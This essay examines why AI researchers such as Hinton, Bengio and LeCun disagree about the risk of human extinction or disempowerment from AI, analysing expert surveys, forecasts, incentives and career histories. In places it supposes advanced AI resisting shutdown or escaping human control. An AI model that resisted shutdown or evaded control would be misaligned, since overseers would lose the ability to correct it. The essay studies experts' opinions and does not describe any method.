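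The AI Impacts survey also roughly measured how much people had engaged with the subject, by asking how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The answers ranged from "very little", for people who couldn't remember thinking about it, to "a great deal", for those with a particular interest. AI Impacts' example for "a little" was that the subject had come up in conversation "a few times".

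Respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the same as all respondents. This suggests that unfamiliarity did not keep them calm. Those who had thought a lot or a great deal about it gave a median of 9%. When asked how high-level machine intelligence would turn out, however, both groups gave a median 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

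The difference between 5% and 9% could mean that thinking about AI risk makes people somewhat more worried, or only that worried people think about it more. Grace and colleagues warn that they can't tell which. But even if "5%" meant little more than "unlikely", people who had hardly thought about AI risk did not dismiss it. How much researchers have thought about the risk might explain why one says 9% and another says 5%, but it can't easily explain the much larger gap between LeCun and Hinton.

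Unworried researchers also blame ignorance for the disagreement, but they see it among people who are worried. The 55% of respondents who attributed other people's concerns largely to misunderstanding may have been thinking of the general public, as Grace and colleagues suggest, and they may be right about the public. Krueger accuses the researchers themselves of misunderstanding. Both sides include some poorly informed people, but that doesn't show that the better-informed people on either side are wrong.

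### What happens when people hear the arguments

An experiment can deal with reverse causation because the experimenter decides who reads what, and Field included a small one. After participants rated the nine statements, the survey software randomly gave each of them one of four short passages and asked for the ratings again. One passage was by Russell, on why advanced AI might not do what we want. Another came from an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was the baseline, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

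Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. They responded to Aschenbrenner's scenario much as they did to the magazine article.

Field takes this as a sign that people hold firm world views and resist changing them, but the experiment was too small to show that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Comparing two groups of that size gives the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which would be very large for a passage that takes less than five minutes to read. Russell's text could have had a useful effect on its readers that Field could not detect.

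In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presented the standard case for existential risk, and asked what they thought. Field used a language model to pick out the objections and counterarguments in 42 of the transcripts, then turned the nine most common into the statements in his survey. AI researchers may therefore say "We can always just turn it off" or "it's too far away" after hearing the case for existential risk.

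The off-switch objection has a well-known reply, so someone who raises it may have missed part of the argument, or may know the reply and think engineers can get around it. Someone who objects that AGI is too far away may understand the whole argument. They could accept that an agent with the wrong goals would resist shutdown and still not worry, because they think nobody will be able to build such an agent for a century. Bengio held a similar view in 2019.

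Some researchers also distrust the kind of argument made for AI risk. Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material written by their colleagues to more philosophical writing. Field relates this to the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between starting from problems in existing systems (the engineering approach) and reasoning about the limit of very advanced systems (the philosophical approach). One of Field's participants complained that a passage had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected to extrapolating from a graph, and pointed out that Moore's law, if it continued for ever, would lead to impossibly small transistors. Both seem to have understood what they read. More reading of the same sort probably wouldn't persuade them, but a real system that resisted shutdown might.

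Experts who discuss the question at greater length don't necessarily converge. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants answer in several rounds and receive summaries of one another's views between rounds. One summary, which an AI system wrote from the experts' comments, describes a dispute about AI with goals of its own. Some experts thought there was no adequate way to control how such goals emerge. Others replied that AI has no true goals, and one attributed any harm to "human values imprinted into the model". Although participants could read the other side's reasons, they still disagreed about whether the danger was plausible. Some thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others found it implausible with current designs.

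The best evidence that hearing the arguments increases worry comes from outside the field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on 89 people who completed surveys before and after the Harvard event in March 2026. They heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him, and then questions from the audience. Their mean estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe rose by about six points, to 56.9%, although 61% gave the same answer as before.

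| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who had heard less of the argument before changed their views more, as the ignorance explanation predicts, since someone who already knows an argument learns little from hearing it again. The experts' small decline comes from just two people, so it doesn't need a separate explanation.

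The study has other weaknesses. It had no control group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of its two authors. After listening to him for an hour, people may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll, and nobody polled them again a month later. Kestin's counterarguments made the event less one-sided, but a talk by LeCun might have moved the same newcomers down by 12 points. If so, the study would show how easily an expert can sway newcomers, but not which arguments well-informed people find convincing. Few in the audience resembled the researchers Krueger complains about, since only eight of the 89 were academic researchers or faculty members of any kind.

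Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well were no more worried than people who had barely heard of them. This is weaker evidence against the idea that knowledge produces worry than it appears, because the audience chose to spend an evening on a book with that title. People who knew little about AI risk and weren't worried about it had little reason to come, so the poorly informed people in the hall were probably far more worried than poorly informed people in general. That could hide a link between knowledge and worry that exists outside the hall. After the talk, people with less earlier exposure gave higher probabilities than the better informed.

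### Why are safety specialists more worried?

People who work on AI safety know the arguments best, and they give high estimates. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. That is two and a half times the median in the latest AI Impacts survey, although the summit question covered every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics.

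Researchers choose whether to work on AI safety, so those outside the field aren't necessarily uninformed about it. Someone who reads the arguments and finds them convincing has a strong reason to enter the field, while someone who finds them weak will probably return to another area, such as computer vision, and won't be included in a survey of safety leaders.

The effect doesn't have to be strong to produce a median of 25%. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 26% of researchers gave a catastrophe at least a 25% chance. Suppose that these researchers were three times as likely as the others to go into safety work, and that none of them changed their minds afterwards. Their share among safety specialists would be

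(3 × 0.26) ÷ (3 × 0.26 + 0.74) ≈ 0.51

If just over half of the specialists are at 25% or more, their median would be about 25%. The factor of three is an assumption, but it seems modest because this career choice depends so much on whether someone thinks the danger is real.

Safety researchers' accounts of their own motives fit this. In interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research in 2026, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risks. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance at about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported that the organisers acknowledge approaching people through their own contacts and over-representing members of safety teams. The twelve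 interviews could therefore give viewers the impression that everyone who understands AI from the inside is frightened.

The specialists' high median isn't evidence that knowledge causes worry, because it would look much the same if worry had led them into alignment research. They could still be right. People can have good reasons for the beliefs that draw them into a field, as many climate scientists presumably did, and years of work on alignment may well have taught the specialists things that their colleagues don't know.

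The specialists' disagreements with one another are more informative. Their estimates at the summit ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. They had all chosen to spend their time on existential risk, and almost all must have known the case for worry. Yet the lowest estimate was no higher than the typical AI researcher's in 2023. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates, with a correlation of −0.25 between the expected date and the risk. This is as weak as the link Field found with familiarity, and in a group of 59 it could be due to chance.

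## Do the pioneers expect more from neural networks?

Someone who thinks AI will soon surpass people at everything has more to fear from it than someone who thinks it will stall. The pioneers might therefore worry more because they expect more from neural networks, regardless of what they know about alignment. For decades, most AI researchers thought neural networks were a dead end, so the field mainly attracted and kept people who expected a great deal from them. If those who stayed until 2012 kept their high expectations, they would now predict human-level AI sooner than their colleagues and take its dangers more seriously. Newer researchers did not need such high expectations to join, because neural networks were the obvious choice by the time they arrived.

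The argument has three premises:

1. The pioneers believed in neural networks when few others did.
2. They still expect more from neural networks than other researchers do.
3. People who expect more from AI see more danger in it.

The history of the field supports the claim that the pioneers believed in neural networks early on. It is much harder to show that they went on expecting more from them than their colleagues did, at least for the two who are famous for worrying about AI risk.

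### Were Hinton and Bengio ahead of the field?

| Time until human-level AI | Before ChatGPT | In 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 20 to 50 years | 20 years or less |
| Bengio | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |
| Surveyed AI researchers (even chance) | 37 years | 24 years |

The bottom row comes from Grace and colleagues, who surveyed researchers in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and again in October 2023. The midpoint of Hinton's earlier range is 35 years, almost the same as the researchers' 37. Bengio's earlier estimate was, if anything, later than theirs. The survey also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), a demanding standard, while Hinton was talking about "general-purpose AI", which could well arrive sooner. So there is no sign that either man expected more than the field did just before the events that alarmed them.

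How the pioneers' forecasts compared with the field's in 2023 depends on the wording of the survey. Half the respondents were asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach given probabilities, and they put a 50% chance 17 years away. The other half were asked how likely HLMI was within given numbers of years, and their answers reached 50% at 34 years. Asking a scientist in an interview how long something will take is closer to the first wording, so Hinton's answer was roughly what an ordinary researcher might have said.

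Bengio did stand out, mainly for his confidence. If he split his remaining 10% evenly between earlier and later dates, he gave human-level AI a 95% chance by 2043, while the researchers as a whole did not reach 50% until 2047. Part of that contrast is an artefact, because averaging many people's forecasts produces a more spread-out forecast than most of them would give individually. (One of those forecasts may be Bengio's own, since Grace and colleagues list him among the participants they thank by name.)

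The two men's surprise is also a problem for the explanation. People who had always expected great things from neural networks should have been less surprised than others by ChatGPT and GPT-4, but both men say these systems surprised them. "We thought AI would happen in decades or centuries," Bengio later said in a TED talk, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

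Researchers who believed in neural networks during the lean years thought they were a better route to AI than the alternatives, but didn't need a view about how long it would take to get there. LeCun stayed with neural networks through those years, yet he doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence. Only 27% of the participants in Field's survey thought existing methods could produce AGI.

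A weaker version of the explanation might still be true. Perhaps long experience with neural networks made Hinton and Bengio quicker to accept that the new systems were real progress. But other researchers changed their forecasts substantially in the same period, so we can check whether their worry changed too.

### Earlier dates, similar risk estimates

ChatGPT was released between the two surveys. From the first to the second, the year by which researchers saw an even chance of HLMI moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. In the six years before the first survey, it had moved by only one year. Grace and colleagues tested the 13-year shift among respondents who had received fixed probabilities and got a *p*-value of 0.0001, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

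If earlier dates make people more worried, estimates of catastrophe should have risen as well. They hardly changed, and by one measure they fell.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Extinction or disempowerment, median | Extinction or disempowerment, mean | Extremely bad outcome, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 5% | 15.7% | 14% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 5% | 16.2% | 9% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 10% | 18.3% | |

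The share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance also fell, from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. When Grace and colleagues asked specifically about people losing control of AI, the median stayed at 10% and the mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4%. Hinton and Bengio became much more worried as their timelines shortened, but the field's average estimate of the danger did not rise as its timelines shortened.

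The figures for extinction are less precise than they look, because only 149 people answered the general question in 2022 and their answers varied widely. The true change in the mean could be anything from a fall of about three percentage points to a rise of about four. The surveys could therefore have missed a modest increase in worry, but not a field-wide increase as large as Bengio's.

The sample also changed between 2022, when the organisers invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 2023, when they added three more conferences and a journal. If the added researchers were less worried than the rest, including them could have hidden a rise in worry. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences had very similar opinions to everyone else, so the change of venues is unlikely to have hidden a rise. This doesn't rule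 out differences in who chose to reply, because the surveys didn't follow the same people from year to year, and AI Impacts has experimented with how much it pays respondents.

There is also a reason why an earlier date need not raise someone's p(doom) at all. If we leave aside catastrophes caused by weaker systems, the probability is roughly

P(catastrophe) = P(HLMI arrives) × P(catastrophe if it arrives)

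Suppose a researcher is 95% sure that HLMI will arrive eventually and thinks it would have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if it did. Her p(doom) is 9.5%, whether she expects HLMI in 2060 or in 2047. The earlier date makes the danger more urgent and more likely to fall within her lifetime, but it raises her p(doom) only if she thinks that having 13 fewer years to prepare would make HLMI more dangerous.

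Bengio did think something like this, since he had been calm earlier because he believed there was plenty of time. Many of the surveyed researchers either hadn't been counting on that time or found another reason for reassurance. ChatGPT may have made AI seem both nearer and more manageable, since it mostly did what its users asked. That is conjecture, but it would explain why the mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell.

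In the December 2024 survey, worry rose as the forecast dates moved closer. The year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance moved five years earlier, to 2042, according to Portfolio.hu, and the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment doubled. The mean rose by only about two percentage points, which is about as large as the margin of error on that rise if half of those who answered one of the three extinction questions got the general version, as in 2023.

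The sizes of the changes don't fit well with the idea that dates drive worry. The mean barely changed when the dates shifted by 13 years, but rose slightly when they shifted by 5. Researchers may have needed time to absorb the implications of what they saw in 2023, or worry may have risen in 2024 for other reasons. The share who would feel most optimistic with "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%, while the total who preferred any slower pace stayed at about a third.

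### Do people who expect faster progress see more danger?

Averages across a field can hide a connection between individuals' beliefs. Suppose the people with the earliest dates are also the most worried. If everyone shifted their dates by the same amount without changing their risk estimates, the connection would remain.

Respondents who had studied in Asia seem to show such a connection. They expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was twice as high. The difference in dates between Asia and North America also appeared in 2016 and 2022, so it is probably not due to chance in one sample.

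But the same respondents, who expected HLMI earlier, were more optimistic than North Americans about its long-run effects. They gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome (15% against 10%) and a lower one to an outcome that was bad on balance (10% against 15%). Both groups gave a median probability of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Even the extinction result compares regions, which differ in many other ways, and it doesn't show whether the individuals who gave early dates also gave high estimates.

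*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, provides better evidence. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at prediction). In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

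| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These are the median expert's answers. The risk by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid world, and forecasters on both sides of the debate said this was because fast progress leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Because the same people judged both worlds, differences in temperament or training can't explain the gap. Presenting the worlds side by side may have exaggerated it, since people who see two scenarios tend to look for a difference between them.

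We can use the figures to estimate how much disagreement about progress could explain. Assume for simplicity that these are the only two possible worlds, and let *q* be the probability that someone gives to rapid progress. If they otherwise agree with the median expert, their risk estimate for 2100 is

2% × (1 − *q*) + 10% × *q*

Someone who puts *q* at 10% arrives at 2.8%, while someone who puts it at 90% arrives at 9.2%. People who agree about everything else could therefore differ threefold in how much they worry because they expect different progress, which is enough to matter for the argument about pioneers.

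Expecting faster progress isn't enough to explain Hinton's worry. In December 2024 he put the probability of human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. The median expert, even when told to assume rapid progress, gave only a 5% chance by 2050 of a catastrophe that could leave 90% of humanity alive. Extinction is a far narrower outcome, so Hinton must disagree with that expert about more than the speed of progress up to 2030.

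In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the groups that expected faster AI progress also gave higher probabilities of serious harm, as the explanation predicts. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters gave a 70% probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. With only three groups, though, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six, and an event of that size would be far smaller than the catastrophes that Hinton and Bengio fear.

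### How far past the human level?

"Expecting more" from neural networks can mean expecting AI to reach human level sooner or to go further beyond it. Hinton's argument that digital copies can pool what they learn is mostly about how far beyond human level AI could go, and Bengio agrees with its conclusion.

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and a 60% chance within 30 years. Both answers were the same as in 2022. Respondents also rated the argument that AI that does nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold in under five years. The median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct, which hadn't changed since 2016.

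So researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner but didn't change their expectations of what would follow. This may partly explain why their risk estimates stayed the same. Someone who expects AI to remain only somewhat ahead of people for decades can hope to correct mistakes along the way, even if that period starts in 2047 instead of 2060.

Hinton and Bengio seem to have changed their minds about both when AI will reach human level and what will happen after that. If so, they now expect more from neural networks than the typical researcher does, but they formed that expectation in 2023, rather than when neural networks were out of favor. The comparison is indirect, because they didn't answer the survey's questions in their interviews. Higher expectations also don't explain LeCun's view, since he once expected human-level AI about as soon as Bengio did and wasn't alarmed.

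### Does having been right about neural networks count?

The pioneers' history could be a reason to trust them, whatever made them worry. Most of the field dismissed neural networks, and the pioneers turned out to be right, so perhaps we should listen when they disagree with the majority again.

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* gives the case for and against this. The post credits the three laureates with 30 to 40 years of knowledge, and with being among the few AI researchers of their generation whose approach worked. They kept working on it from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s despite little progress. By the same standard, the post discounts the views of researchers whose methods have achieved less, whether or not they worry about AI risk. Its examples are Judea Pearl, who is worried and is known for Bayesian networks, and Melanie Mitchell, who is not worried and worked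 on genetic algorithms.

That rule seems too strict. It would also discount Stuart Russell, an outsider to deep learning whose argument Bengio later accepted. Building a successful system is good evidence that someone understands how to make such systems work, but success with image recognition doesn't obviously make anyone better at judging whether an agent would resist being switched off.

The post's main objection is that the pioneers may have been right for the wrong reasons. They chose neural networks because brains are made of neurons. The post quotes Hinton: "My father was a biologist, so I was thinking in biological terms." According to the post, neural networks probably succeed because they can represent information in very many dimensions, which has little to do with resembling brains, and backpropagation is not much like the way people learn.

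A commenter replies that the pioneers wanted to imitate the brain because it is so capable, and that they did find capable networks by doing so. This is a fair point, since an analogy can be a good guide to research even if it is wrong about the mechanism. But while the analogy helped the pioneers choose a method, it gave them little help in predicting how far that method would go once companies scaled it up. The post notes that, like nearly everyone else, they failed to foresee the acceleration of the few years before 2023.

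Hinton's worry came partly from giving up the analogy with the brain. Another comment recalls an interview in which he said he became concerned while working on a more brain-like learning algorithm, when he realised that backpropagation was going to be better than anything inspired by the brain. His early success depended on taking the brain as a model, so it isn't enough reason to trust a warning based on abandoning that model.

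Having been right still counts for something. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of researchers have excellent judgement about AI and that each of them had a 50% chance of backing neural networks in the lean years, while everyone else had a 10% chance. Among those who backed neural networks, the share with excellent judgement would be

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 0.36

The bet would raise our confidence in a researcher from 10% to 36%. LeCun made the same bet in the same years as Hinton and Bengio, so it would raise our confidence in all three equally. We therefore can't use it to decide which of them to believe about loss of control.

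*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* concludes that the three deserve more weight than most other sources, but that no individual expert deserves very much on this subject. It gives the example of the writer's friend, who became convinced of the danger after hearing Hinton. LeCun's disagreement strengthens the case for that caution, since the friend would have formed a different view if he had happened to hear LeCun first.

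### How well do AI experts forecast?

The pioneers' failure to foresee recent progress would count against them more if other experts had done better. Grace and colleagues point out that specialists often forecast badly even in their own subjects, and that the respondents to their survey disagreed so widely that most of them must be far from the truth.

The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording. In 2023 they gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but gave the same odds for every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap of almost 70 years between two milestones that sound nearly identical. Portfolio.hu reports that the gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey. Researchers also gave later dates for 15 of 18 specific tasks that they had first judged in 2016, even though they had come to think that human-level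 AI was nearer.

A record of accurate short-term forecasts would be a better reason to trust somebody than a famous bet from the 1980s. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant. That year of results therefore gave no reason to trust either group more. Epoch AI also cautions that large gains on benchmarks may not lead to broader effects on society, so somebody could predict the scores well and still be wrong about the danger.

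Forecasts can also go out of date almost at once. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added results for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Anyone who had already answered could not have taken those results into account.

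Grace and colleagues defend surveys like theirs partly on the grounds that the average of many poor guesses can be fairly accurate. That would be a reason to prefer the field's answer to those of two famous individuals. But averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. In 2022 Hinton and the surveyed researchers expected human-level AI at about the same time, and a little over a year later both expected it much sooner. The whole field seems to have made a similar mistake, which averaging could not have corrected.

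## Do incentives, career stage or temperament explain the difference?

People's views on AI can also depend on things that have little to do with the technology, such as their jobs. A researcher whose salary depends on building AI has a motive to think it safe, or at least to say so, while a retired professor can say what he likes. Both sides like explanations of this kind, but nobody can observe a motive directly, and most of these explanations would fit the opposite result equally well, so the result we have gives them little support. For example, company researchers might play down the danger to protect their product, or play it up to make the product sound powerful. Cases where someone's circumstances changed are more useful, because we can check whether their opinion changed too.

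### Who can afford to speak?

Hinton left Google at the end of April 2023. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", as Inquirer's *Google AI pioneer says he quit to speak freely about technology's 'dangers'* (2023) reported. He added that the company had "acted very responsibly", according to WHDH's *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's dangers*. He is usually said to have quit to warn the world.

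His longer accounts of why he left are less dramatic. He told Lazarus in an interview for The Spectator that his reasons were "complicated". He was 75, and he found technical work harder because it meant remembering so many fine details. In June 2024 he told an interviewer at the University of Edinburgh that he had left "because I was old" and had used the opportunity to warn people. He may have wanted both to retire and to speak more freely, but these accounts make his departure weaker evidence that the job had kept him quiet. He had worked there only half-time, and he had voiced his worry on CBS in March, before he left.

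Bengio fits the explanation even less well. He was a university professor both in 2019, when he was calm about AI risk, and in 2023, when he was worried, so a new freedom to speak can't explain why his opinion changed. LeCun, by contrast, has left Meta and still isn't worried about extinction, although he now has his own company to promote.

Freedom explains who speaks publicly better than it explains who is worried. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the founders and half of the newcomers are worried, but 80% of the worried founders say so in public and only 10% of the worried newcomers do. The public would then hear warnings from 40% of founders and 5% of newcomers, an eightfold difference, even though worry was equally common in both groups.

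Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers at AI companies choose sensible-sounding words for the press. But he hears "the same people express fear privately", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was well placed to know. However, he was resigning in protest, and colleagues may have confided most readily in someone who shared their fears. Some people with a lot to lose do voice their concerns in public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

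If worried researchers keep quiet to protect their careers, anonymous surveys should show more worry than the public debate suggests. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half of researchers did put the risk at 10% or more. But in the 2023 round, those with long careers were no more worried than the rest. Eminent and junior researchers may therefore hold similar beliefs about the danger but differ in how often they talk about it.

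Company money could still affect what researchers actually believe. In Field's survey, industry researchers were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But the industry group's averages are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that it had only 14 people. In a group that small, a gap of 0.3 is about one standard error. Industry researchers were also less likely than others to answer the AI Impacts survey in 2023. They may have been more cautious or had less time for surveys.

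### Attachment to a life's work

People who have spent decades building neural networks have a strong reason to hope that the technology is harmless. If attachment to their own work determined how much researchers worry about AI risk, the pioneers would worry least.

Bengio wrote his essay on the psychology of AI researchers partly to correct a BBC headline saying he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had told the BBC that the situation was "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people inside the field, himself included. On some days he wishes he could brush aside thoughts about the risks, as he did before 2023, but he can't because he has a small grandchild. Krueger suspects that all three laureates were similarly inclined to avoid such thoughts in the years after AlexNet, because neural networks were finally starting to work after decades as the underdog, and that made it hard to ask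 whether their success was a good thing.

Attachment probably delayed Bengio's change of mind and can't have caused it. This makes his warning somewhat more credible, since people don't often talk themselves into painful beliefs.

Fearing that your invention could end humanity may have its compensations, though, because it requires believing that the invention is among the most important ever made. Founders can also accept the danger without condemning themselves. Hinton consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work, WHDH reported. He told Lazarus that the decision to work on AI had been wise at the time, because the benefits looked certain and the risks remote. Even so, he said in 2025 that he could see the threat intellectually but hadn't come to terms with it emotionally, according to the transcript in The Singju Post.

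Newer researchers have a different reason to resist the conclusion that AI is dangerous. Hinton, at 75, only had to reinterpret his past work, but a 30-year-old researcher who accepts the danger may have to give up a job or retrain in a less fashionable subject. Attachment to a future career could therefore keep newcomers calm, even if attachment to past work would be expected to do the same for founders, and it is hard to say which effect is stronger. Bengio had to reconsider both his past work and his plans, because he was still working towards human-level AI when he began to doubt that anyone should build it.

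### Charges of exaggeration

Later in 2023, Ng told the Australian Financial Review that big technology companies were "lying" about some AI risks to bring in strict regulation and shut out competitors, VentureBeat reported. His greatest fear was that lobbyists would use exaggerated risks such as extinction to win rules that suppress open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

LeCun made a milder charge. He accepted that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but said they were wrong. In his view, a superiority complex led them to think that they could be trusted with powerful AI and the general public could not.

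The accusation of commercial motives fits the AI companies better than it fits Hinton or Bengio. Hinton had just left one of the companies that stood to gain, and Bengio worked at a university. Krueger points out that AI safety research is older than Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so these companies can't have invented the fear to sell their products, though they could still have found it useful.

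The accusers had interests too. LeCun, for example, was then chief AI scientist at Meta, and in the same exchange he praised the company for releasing its models openly, which strict rules might have ended. If motives count as evidence, they count against almost everyone, including safety researchers, who could lose funding if the risk turned out to be small, and developers, who could lose revenue if it turned out to be large. Bengio asks people on both sides, himself included, to look for self-serving biases in their own thinking. He considers being certain of doom as closed-minded as ridiculing other people's fears as "science fiction".

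The charge returned in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. According to Axios, many people saw his post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a public-relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) explained that sceptics think such talk makes a company's products seem all-powerful.

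But Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which he would be unlikely to say if he were trying to impress investors. Even a sincere warning could still benefit Anthropic by raising its share price.

Attention is another possible reward, and Hinton has received a great deal of it. He hardly needed it for his reputation, because he had won the Turing Award four years before he began to warn about AI. According to the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he hoped when he won the prize in 2024 that it would make people take his fears more seriously. That hope is consistent with both sincere concern and enjoyment of being listened to.

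### Age and stubbornness

The physicist Max Planck remarked that new scientific truths gain acceptance less because their opponents change their minds than because those opponents die. If this rule, which historians call Planck's principle, is right, older scientists should keep the views they formed when they were young. Bao and colleagues documented that established researchers were slow to take up deep learning, which fits the principle. Hinton is an exception, since he changed his mind about AI at 75. Under Planck's principle, we would have expected the founders to be the last people to see danger in neural networks.

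Eminence doesn't guarantee good judgement in a new field either, as Hinton learned when he was a student. His supervisor in Edinburgh, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had been a professor of chemistry at Cambridge in his early thirties. He turned to neural networks at about 40, but gave them up around the time Hinton arrived in 1972. Terry Winograd's thesis, about a program that could follow instructions to move blocks, had helped persuade him that intelligence needed explicit symbols and rules. Hinton told the University of Edinburgh that he and Longuet-Higgins argued about it for years, often shouting.

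This is one case, told by the man who won the argument. It is still a reason to be careful about how much weight to give Hinton's own prize, which was for physics. He understands how neural networks learn as well as anyone, but he has no comparable record of predicting how governments or companies will behave, and several of his warnings depend on such predictions.

The Edinburgh interview is also the best evidence for an explanation based on temperament. Nearly everybody there told Hinton that neural networks were a waste of time. He would promise to switch to the symbolic approach if he had no results in six months, and then ask for another six. He thinks nobody understood his first talk to the research group, in 1973. Someone who can stand that for decades is unlikely to keep quiet about his fears because his colleagues might laugh at them.

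However, stubbornness should make people keep their opinions, and Hinton reversed his within months. LeCun is just as willing to contradict the majority, though he does it by attacking language models. Hinton also doesn't credit his survival entirely to his character. His father was a Fellow of the Royal Society, as was Longuet-Higgins, who would have found it embarrassing to get rid of Hinton. Other stubborn students in the 1970s must have lacked such protection or bet on a method that never worked, and nobody interviews them about AI, so we can't tell from the survivors how stubborn people in general react to AI risk.

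Self-interest alone would make a researcher fear AI more at 27 than at 77, because more of the danger would fall within their lifetime. Hinton, then 77, said "I'm going to be out of here soon" in the interview in The Singju Post, before explaining that he worries about his children and their generation. Retirement may help to explain why he has given so many interviews, since they no longer take time away from research, but he was already worried before he retired.

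### Narrow problems in a successful field

Newer researchers may also worry less because of what they work on. Hinton went to Edinburgh to build a machine that would learn to understand language without any innate grammar, and Bengio describes most of his career as a search for the principles of intelligence. A researcher who joined the field in 2018 could have a good career making image classifiers slightly more accurate without ever needing an opinion about human-level AI.

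Krueger met people like this at conferences in about 2016. When strangers asked what he worked on, he said he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They thought that was cool, and told him about their own work on computer vision or bandit algorithms (methods for choosing among options with unknown payoffs). If he asked whether they worried that AI might destroy the world, they said they didn't really know and mostly thought about their own area. He felt as if they thought he was in a cult and wanted to change the subject before he could explain his beliefs.

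This illustrates the explanation but proves little. Krueger admits that he still doesn't know what was going on. Some of the strangers may never have thought about the question, and others may have thought about it, disagreed with him, and not wanted to argue during a coffee break. Some experienced researchers were also indifferent at the time. Ng was comparing the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars, and Bengio thought the problem deserved the attention of only a few people, though both had spent years on the broadest questions in the field.

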